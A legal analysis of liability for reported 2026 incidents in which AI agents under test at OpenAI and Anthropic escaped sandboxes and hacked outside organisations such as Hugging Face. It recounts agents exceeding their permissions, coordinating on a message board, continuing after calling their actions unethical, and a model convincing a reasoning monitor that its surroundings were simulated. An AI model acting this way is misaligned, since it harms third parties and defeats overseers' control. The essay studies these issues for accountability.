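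The Commission could answer that the companies' poor risk assessment was the breach. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that developers are expected, under the EU's code of practice, to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Those risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

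This argument is fairly good for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI later released it, but much weaker for the prototype. Pistillo himself thinks the Act arguably covers unreleased models that a company uses internally, but not the testing that comes before. So it might matter whether OpenAI's staff were already using the prototype for ordinary work, and whether any of them were doing so in the EU. Anthropic couldn't rely on the exclusion for tests of any models that were already on sale, because it covers only testing before release.

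The exclusion also does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to collect data. That definition does not describe an accidental escape, even if the Commission were to argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face. AISI's deliberate use of the open internet comes closer to the definition, but Britain is no longer in the EU.

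Even if a case succeeded, Hugging Face would receive none of the fine to pay for its new servers. The case could also provoke the United States. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The EU can perhaps take that risk because its market is so large. Kenya could pass the same law, but a developer that disliked it could stop selling there, and the developer's agents could still reach Kenyan hospitals.

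## What negligence law and computer-crime law ask of a developer

To recover its costs, Hugging Face would have to sue, and the obvious claim against OpenAI is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant breached this duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. These four elements are much the same in Britain and across the American states, though the details vary.

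### Duty to a stranger

Hugging Face and OpenAI had no contract about model testing, but a negligence claim doesn't need one. In the British case Donoghue v. Stevenson (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer that she said contained a snail. A friend had bought the bottle, so she had no contract with the café or the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty, because people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they ought to have in mind. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has had a similar rule in its civil code since 1872.

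Courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another does. The closest precedent for an escaped AI agent may be Home Office v. Dorset Yacht (1970). Seven young offenders, taken to an island for training, escaped while the prison officers supervising them were in bed. They boarded a yacht and ran it into another one. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, because they had control over the boys and the boys were likely to escape by boat. A developer has more control over its agents than the officers had over the boys, since it can switch them off.

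Lord Diplock, one of the judges, limited the duty to people with property near the place of escape. That limit is no help on the internet, where an agent can reach almost any company as easily as any other. OpenAI would probably owe Hugging Face a duty under any sensible limit, because OpenAI's agents had been using Hugging Face's site since May. One of the 9,000 targets that Anthropic's model scanned would find it harder to show that Anthropic owed it a duty.

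### Breach and the Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). After a tug's crew rearranged mooring lines in New York Harbor, a barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank. The barge owner's employee, who should have been aboard, had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Under his test, failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

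Suppose a developer could remove two risks to outsiders by spending $2 million to move its hacking tests to a separate network. All the figures are invented.

| Loss to outsiders | Chance without the network | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1% | $0.5 million |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | $5 million |
| Both risks together | | $5.5 million |

The first risk alone does not justify the network, because the network costs $2 million and the risk amounts to only $0.5 million. The second risk brings the total to $5.5 million, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't build the network. This would still be true if the network removed only half of each risk, since half of $5.5 million is $2.75 million.

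The result depends heavily on the chance of the $5 billion loss, and nobody can measure that chance. At 0.03%, the cost and the benefit would be equal, and at 0.01% the developer could reasonably do without the network. Claimants might try to use the companies' own figures. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Both statements are about AI in general, so they are weak evidence of the risk of a particular test.

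A claim against OpenAI would not have to rely on the catastrophe. By 6 July its agents had escaped once and taken over an internal service, so the chance of another escape was far above 1%. If it was 10%, the $50 million loss alone would justify spending up to $5 million on prevention. OpenAI also had cheaper options, such as running its existing monitor on these evaluations or delaying the restart.

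Jurors seldom hear about the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, and they may dislike a company that did the arithmetic and left strangers to bear the risk. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that it had rejected cheap fixes to the Pinto's fuel tank. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented analysis can rebut an accusation of recklessness. This is good advice for a developer that made a sensible decision, but the record will help the claimant if the decision was bad.

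OpenAI could also argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, has already objected that California's lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hand rejected this kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand still held the owners of these two liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and before 21 July it would have helped OpenAI somewhat, since even the British government's institute was giving agents internet access.

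Proving carelessness will be harder while the industry is still working out its norms. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will require claimants to prove negligence if the courts see AI as socially useful. (Another section covers liability without fault.) Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light. The inference would be strong against Anthropic, because a sealed sandbox does not normally have a live internet connection unless someone was careless. It would be weaker against OpenAI, whose agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A claimant against OpenAI would do better to rely on the decision to restart.

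### Causation

A company suing a developer has less to prove about causation than a government complaining about another state's failure to regulate. If OpenAI had not resumed the evaluations on 7 July, the agents running them would not have attacked Hugging Face a few days later. If the claimant relies on poor monitoring instead, it must show that an alarm would have gone off in time and that someone would have acted on it. OpenAI's estimate of when its monitor would have raised the alarm supports the first point. But its staff had let a run continue after the alert of 27 June, so OpenAI could argue that another alert might have made no difference.

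Hugging Face users also contributed to the harm by leaving their credentials exposed online. Without those credentials, the agents might have failed or taken longer. The users' mistakes would not normally excuse OpenAI, because a harm can have several legal causes and hacking agents look for exposed credentials.

### Which losses the law compensates

Negligence law readily compensates for injuries and damaged property, but much less readily for purely financial loss. In Spartan Steel v. Martin (1973), workmen in Birmingham cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The English Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal. It refused the £1,767 in profit lost on four more batches that the factory could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's property.

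California's leading case on negligence claims for purely financial losses arose from a gas-storage well near Los Angeles that began leaking in 2015. Thousands of households moved out for months, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claim because they had suffered no injury or property damage, and because the court saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected businesses should recover. The Trail Smelter arbitrators had rejected a similar claim for lost trade.

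Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses because the agents entered its own systems. A court might treat a server as damaged property if its owner has to rebuild it, even though the hardware still works. American judges have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether wiping data is physical damage. Hugging Face's best claim is for the servers it rebuilt. It could probably recover the forensic specialists' fees only if the court accepted that claim. Copying the code repositories damaged nothing, so any loss from that looks purely financial. If the attack had taken Hugging Face offline, its customers' lost sales would have been about as hard to recover as those of the shops near the gas well.

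This rule makes negligence a weak deterrent for AI intrusions, which mostly cause financial loss. The loss (L) in the Hand formula includes everything that outsiders stand to lose. A developer that considers only its own liability will leave out the losses that outsiders cannot recover, and so will spend too little on precautions.

### The victim's own security, and the contractor's share

Most American states, like Britain, reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault. If Hugging Face lost $10 million (an invented figure) and a court found it 20% to blame, it would recover $8 million. Alabama is one of the few states where a claimant who was at all careless usually gets nothing. In Carroll Towing, the barge owner was a claimant and bore part of the loss because its employee was ashore.

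OpenAI could ask why users' credentials were enough to start an intrusion that ended with control of production servers. Hugging Face could answer that the agents also used previously unknown flaws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That goes a little too far, because a company like Hugging Face needs decent security against criminals anyway. A court would probably expect it to have ordinary defences, but not to be able to hold off 700 cooperating agents. What counts as ordinary will change as such attacks become more common.

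Anthropic's case also involves a contractor, Irregular, which built the test environment. A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, but it is liable for its own. Anthropic could itself have checked for an internet connection and watched the runs as they happened. A victim would therefore have a reasonable claim against both companies.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the victim had $4 million in financial losses and a court found Anthropic 70% at fault and Irregular 30%. In California, the victim could collect the whole $4 million from Anthropic, which could then try to recover $1.2 million from Irregular. Some other states would limit Anthropic's payment to $2.8 million, so the victim would lose the rest if Irregular could not pay. The contract between Anthropic and Irregular may shift the cost from one to the other,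 but it cannot reduce what they owe the victim, who never agreed to it.

### Why the hacking laws fit badly

If a person had done to Hugging Face what the agents did, it would very probably have been a crime. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), also lets victims sue. It would suit Hugging Face's losses much better than negligence law does, because victims can recover the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems if their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

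The CFAA is difficult to apply here because its basic offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the statute, partly to protect people who opened someone else's files by accident.

Cohen and colleagues think a clause covering anyone who "recklessly causes damage" offers a way round this. They argue that a company might be reckless if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But the clause applies recklessness only to the damage. The defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, so the clause doesn't cover a developer that carelessly let its agents out.

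The precedents they cite have the same limitation. The defendants in those cases meant their software to reach the machines it damaged, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack only the test programs. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he had meant only to get the program into other people's computers, not to do any damage. In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a federal court let a customer's claim proceed over unintended damage from a remote software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to the car.

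A claimant could try to rely on the agents' state of mind, since some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were "out of scope and unethical". Companies are often responsible for what their employees intend, but an AI agent is not legally an employee. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Willful blindness looks more promising. American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, but carelessness is not enough. Nothing public suggests that the staff who saw the message board were trying not to find out about Hugging Face. The New York Times reported that employees had given warnings about monitoring. Those warnings would be better evidence, especially if executives understood that agents were already reaching outsiders' systems.

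OpenAI would also raise another defence under the CFAA, which bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. A court might reject this defence on the ground that running a dangerous test is different from designing a program badly.

British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to get access and knows that the access is unauthorised. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the Act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of serious cyber harm. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the defendant must still know that its act is unauthorised. Anthropic came closest to the required intent, because it told Claude to break into a target. But it thought the target was fictional, so it did not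 know that Claude was entering real companies' systems without permission.

Parliament or Congress could make careless release a crime. Lawmakers would need to be cautious, because researchers who face prison if a sandbox fails may stop testing how well models hack. In June President Trump ordered federal prosecutors to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but an executive order cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute.

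### California's rule against blaming the AI

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm alleged. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a civil claim in California just by pointing out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

AB 316 mainly stops a developer from treating its agent as an independent wrongdoer whose decision broke the chain of causation. It leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care and that no one could have predicted the escape, and Anthropic could still blame Irregular. The victim must still prove every element of negligence.

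Banning one defence also does not prove intent. If a statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, the claimant still has to prove that knowledge. This will matter in a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an American legal nonprofit, filed against OpenAI on 29 September.

LASST relies on California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" another's computer (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). That wording fits better than the CFAA's when a developer's agents do the hacking, but the statute still requires knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

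### Investigations and lawsuits

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in fourteen other states, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests like ExploitGym until it could show that it could control them. The letter did not oblige OpenAI to stop the tests, but it made destroying documents much riskier, since a court could later penalise the company for doing so.

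The Alabama Attorney General (2026), Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena three weeks later. He is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws. These laws fit the case poorly, because Hugging Face complains that OpenAI's agents hacked it, not that OpenAI misled it as a customer. State attorneys general use these laws because they have the power to enforce them, but they cannot bring a negligence claim on Hugging Face's behalf. A developer that had never promised the public anything about its testing would be harder to pursue under these laws.

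Three lawsuits followed in the San Francisco Superior Court, all relying on California's Unfair Competition Law:

| Filed | Claimant | Defendants | Main allegation | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | LASST | OpenAI | The attack broke California's hacking statute and was an unfair business practice | An order against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents |
| 12 November | Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | The companies are building systems that they know they cannot control | An order to stop developing the most advanced models |
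| 16 November | State of California | OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about its testing and created a public nuisance | Changes to its practices, civil penalties, and surrender of profits |

The Unfair Competition Law lets private claimants seek court orders and restitution, but not damages, and only if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief people about the attack. That may be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

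The nonprofits, which share some lawyers with LASST, filed a much more ambitious suit in November. They cite some further incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, but rely heavily on the companies' own warnings about extinction and other catastrophes. A judge would find it far easier to order a sealed sandbox than to halt an industry, so LASST's narrower request seems more likely to succeed if the court accepts its reading of the hacking statute.

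California has the strongest position, because the attorney general does not have to show injury to his own office. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court accepts this, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that the July attack was unforeseeable.

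The penalties could be trivial or huge, depending on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the maximum total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every Californian whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards, the total could be far larger.

Of the claims in these lawsuits, public nuisance is the closest to the no-harm rule, because it concerns a continuing danger to the public that the court can order the defendant to remove. California's courts have been fairly receptive to such claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order requiring former makers of lead paint to pay for removing it from older homes. But an unsafe test that has ended is less obviously a continuing danger than paint on a wall, so much will depend on what OpenAI has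 changed since July.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. Two of its ten claims are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In late September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The original case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, so a ruling on negligence might not settle what OpenAI owes to third parties.

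No organisation that the agents broke into appears to have sued by early December. News reports of a Hugging Face lawsuit probably refer to LASST's, to which Hugging Face is not a party. When Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was asked on 31 July about suing OpenAI, he replied "We don't want to", according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). He said that AI needed more collaboration, and that a startup of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will to go to court. He also called the attack a crime and wanted the law to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

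Money may soon be less of an obstacle to suing. In November Nvidia was completing a $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to Goodtech's *Nous continuerons à nous battre pour l'IA open source* (2026). But Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and may not want to sue a major customer.

A lawsuit could at least get Hugging Face the information it wants. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue had asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the agents did. An American court, unlike an international court, can order a defendant to hand over such records and punish it for refusing. Getting the records may still take a while. California says OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

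Other organisations may also have claims. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of them that its agents entered their systems, and that California says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Many of them may have lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Hugging Face has until at least July 2028 to sue under the CFAA, which generally allows two years.

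## Whether developers should owe each other what neighbouring states owe

In a negligence case the claimant has to wait for a loss, and by then the developer's important decisions may be months old. Neighbouring states owe each other duties that begin earlier. One could argue by analogy that developers should too:

1. A party that alone controls a dangerous source, which outsiders can neither inspect nor stop, owes them prevention, assessment and warning.
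2. Developers have this kind of control over their models in training and testing, and some of those models are dangerous.
3. So developers owe outsiders these duties before any harm occurs.

The first premise generalises the original justification for the no-harm rule, which was that a state may not itself deal with a danger on its neighbour's territory. The conclusion is about what developers ought to owe. Due diligence would need what *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) calls a "hook" to bind companies, in this case a statute or a contract.

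### Control, and the courts above it

Developers have a lot of control over how dangerous a test is. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, a setup that only OpenAI could have chosen.

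The premise is about who decides whether and how a test runs, and OpenAI kept that power throughout, even if it had lost control of its agents. The risk of losing control does show why the duty should be an obligation of conduct, since a developer can take a sensible precaution and still fail. When Anthropic tried out new software for checking its models' written reasoning, the software missed the incident that worried the company most. Claude Mythos 5 had kept insisting that its surroundings were simulated, which led the software to the same conclusion.

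Outsiders could learn very little about what had happened. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. If industry insiders couldn't find out what had happened, a hospital couldn't have either. OpenAI's control was not completely exclusive, because a cloud company can disconnect servers and a government can order a halt, but both would first have to learn that something was wrong.

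The biggest difference between companies and states is that companies are subject to legislatures and courts. That weakens the case for borrowing from international law, since a parliament can impose duties on developers directly. British law already does this for physical risks. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to avoid, so far as is reasonably practicable, exposing people they don't employ to risks to their health or safety. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over poorly maintained cooling towers, which could have released legionella bacteria into the surrounding streets. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

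So a legislature could justify these duties without mentioning Trail Smelter. The environmental rules would still help it draft the statute, because they cover assessment and warning in more detail than a general duty of care does. They would also be useful between an American and a Chinese developer, which in practice have no common court.

Companies can already ask a judge to stop something that is about to injure them, but only if they know about it. In early July, Hugging Face could not have asked for an order against a test it had never heard of.

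### Risks that run one way

The leading developers could also settle these duties among themselves by contract, but they would be bargaining over the risks they pose to each other, which are probably a small part of the total.

Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers could each spend $2 million a year on better sandboxes. Each developer's sandboxes would spare the other an expected loss of $1 million and spare everyone else $5 million. If both built them, they would spend $4 million to prevent $12 million in expected losses. But each would pay $2 million for only $1 million of protection, so neither would sign a contract requiring both to build them.

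The incidents of 2026 resembled the $5 million much more than the $1 million. The victims included a hosting company, a cloud company's customer and a volunteer who maintains free software. As far as anyone knows, none of them was running tests that endangered OpenAI or Anthropic.

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that fairness in liability depends on whether people expose each other to similar risks. Two pilots who collide in mid-air have done so, and it is reasonable to ask which of them was careless. If a plane falls on a house, however, the people inside have imposed no comparable risk on the pilot. Fletcher was defending liability without fault, but his reasoning also supports a demanding duty to prevent harm to people who impose no such risk themselves. Canada could accept limits on its smelters partly because it wanted the same protection from American ones, whereas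 a software maintainer has nothing similar to offer OpenAI.

This changes the conclusion of the analogy with neighbouring states. Developers should owe these duties to third parties in general, and to each other only because they could also be harmed.

Developers do share one large risk, since an accident at any of them could lead to regulation of all of them. American nuclear companies had the same worry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit each plant and grade it. Poor grades can raise a company's insurance premiums. The institute has a good reputation and is probably the best precedent for developers policing each other. But it had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little reason to fear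 what the others might do with the inspection results.

### What a rival could do with the information

AI developers have reason to fear owing each other the duties that neighbouring states owe. An honest assessment of a hacking test would reveal to rivals how capable an unreleased model is, and perhaps when it will go on sale. A rival with the right to be consulted, which neighbouring states have under the 2001 articles, could also keep raising objections to delay a release.

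The duty to consult therefore suits developers poorly. The assessment should go to a regulator or an outside assessor, because neither has a competing product. A victim needs only the warning, which the developer can write without explaining how the model works.

Developers' resources are as unequal as states', but a small laboratory that can't build a monitoring system like OpenAI's can still rent an isolated network or leave a dangerous test to someone else.

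Competition law complicates any duty developers owe each other. American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and successful claimants can recover three times their losses. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not collaborating more. The lawyers became harder to reassure in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

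The worry is well founded for an agreement to slow down. A lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of making one, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and some critics of big technology companies agree. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

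A developer doesn't need an antitrust exemption to warn a victim, because a warning is not an agreement and the recipient usually isn't a competitor. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that even competitors were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing information about cyber threats, if the sharing was properly designed. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. A statute requiring sealed sandboxes would carry even less antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with each other.

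### A clause, applied to July

Unlike a duty in negligence, duties modelled on the no-harm rule could be broken without any damage. A short clause for a statute or a contract might read:

> Before training or testing an AI agent that could break into outsiders' systems, a developer must assess in writing how this might happen and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to outsiders. If an alarm suggests that an agent is acting outside its permissions, the developer must pause the run unless it establishes within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If an agent has reached a system outside its permissions, the developer must search its records for outsiders at risk and warn each of them within 24 hours of identifying them. The developer may restart the run only with written approval from someone independent of the team running it. A developer that omits any of these steps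 breaks this clause, even if nobody is harmed.

The 30 minutes come from OpenAI, which now expects its staff to apply that limit to the most severe alerts.

Under this clause, OpenAI would have been in breach well before the attack on Hugging Face. Paragraph 3 would have required it to search its records in late May, so a warning about the exposed tokens could have reached Hugging Face about six weeks before the break-in. Letting the run continue on 27 June would have broken paragraph 2. Paragraph 4 would have brought in somebody new before the restart on 7 July. That person might have asked what else the agents had been doing with the broken service, and heard about the message board.

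Developers would object to the number of pauses. If OpenAI lost control of agents as often as California alleges, stopping a large run each time would be expensive. But not stopping was also expensive, since OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and the company called the cost and delay significant.

A more serious weakness is that Hugging Face would not have known about any of these breaches. It could have asked a court to enforce the clause only after somebody told it what was happening inside OpenAI. The idea of breach without damage is therefore useful only if someone other than the developer can see the breach.

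### What the companies have already agreed to

Three existing arrangements could carry some of these duties:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it offers outsiders | If a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Possibly safer models, but no warning | Nothing, because sharing is voluntary |
| Embedded assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI, with independent organisations | Published findings | A critical report |
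| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Audited controls, but no warning | No set penalty |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* explains that those capabilities include model autonomy, so OpenAI could have used the channel in May to tell other members that its agents were leaving each other notes. This would have helped Anthropic more than Hugging Face, which is not a member. In a separate guide, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident response and places affected parties under incident response.

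Members seem most eager to cooperate against a common threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. Their interest is reciprocal, like the $1 million in the earlier example. Even in this case, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

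Assessors who work inside a developer come closest to solving the problem of breaches that outsiders can't see. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Other arrangements give evaluators less access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

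Access of this kind might have exposed the message board in May, if it covered training runs. Comparing assessors to bank examiners overstates assessors' power, though, because examiners work for a government that can give orders to the bank. Even examiners can fail, as when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 with 31 Federal Reserve findings against it unresolved. An assessor who finds an escaped agent also needs permission to tell the victim at once, without waiting for a report to be redacted.

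President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to see that problems get fixed. The companies also promised to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

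Read literally, that promise is an obligation of result, which is more than the no-harm rule demands of states. But Trump called the Accord only "morally binding". It originally had no timetable either. The companies have since accepted dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
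- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet every date it has been set before an auditor has examined a single sandbox. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

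The Accord may still have some legal effect. A company that publicly promises audited controls and doesn't have them is easier to accuse of deceiving the public, which is roughly what California already alleges against OpenAI. A negligence claimant could also cite the promises as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

The president's signature gives the companies less protection from antitrust law than they might assume. They are competitors who have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In 1940, in a case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the US Supreme Court held that encouragement from government officials was no defence to an antitrust charge. Meetings about when to release models might expose the companies to such a charge, though meetings about sandboxes should not.

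### Whether diligence becomes paperwork

Large companies have been doing another kind of due diligence for over a decade, and its record gives reason for caution. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for harm they may be doing to people's rights, act on what they find, track the results and report on them. Unlike the due diligence of states, this is a management process, which a company can carry out without changing much.

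In 2020 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies in high-risk industries, gave nearly half of them no points for human rights due diligence.

Checks can also miss the danger. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had inspected two of the factories inside against their clients' social standards, but the audits did not cover the building's structure. An auditor who reviews an AI developer's policies but never tests whether an agent can escape containment would make the same mistake.

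France turned the voluntary process into law in 2017. Its vigilance law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan that identifies serious risks to people and the environment, including risks from their suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest can send a formal notice and, three months later, ask a court to order compliance. Nobody has to be injured first, so French law already recognises a breach without damage, as the clause above would.

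The results are mixed. Parliament had included fines of up to €10 million for companies without a proper plan, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duty was too vague to punish. Campaigners who gave notice to the oil company Total in 2019 over a project in Uganda lost on procedural grounds in 2023, without a ruling on whether its plan was adequate. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, partly by identifying its risks more precisely. But the judges declined to impose the specific measures that a trade union wanted, which largely fits the concern that such duties produce paperwork.

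Legislators could also weaken a law on AI testing once the memory of July 2026 fades. The European Union's 2024 directive on due diligence originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales. Before it applied, businesses complained about the burden, and the EU raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, dropped the common European rules on civil liability, and put off compliance until 2029.

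A company's size is a poor threshold for AI because a tiny company can run a very dangerous test. The threshold should depend on what the model can do and which safeguards are off.

Due diligence may be less likely to turn into paperwork in AI than in the clothing industry. A clothing company may have thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries, and nobody can watch them all. A developer runs its tests on computers it controls or rents, and the logs record nearly everything. An inspector can put an agent in the sandbox and see whether it gets out. The written assessment and the board's review are the parts most likely to turn into paperwork, because nobody can test them so directly.

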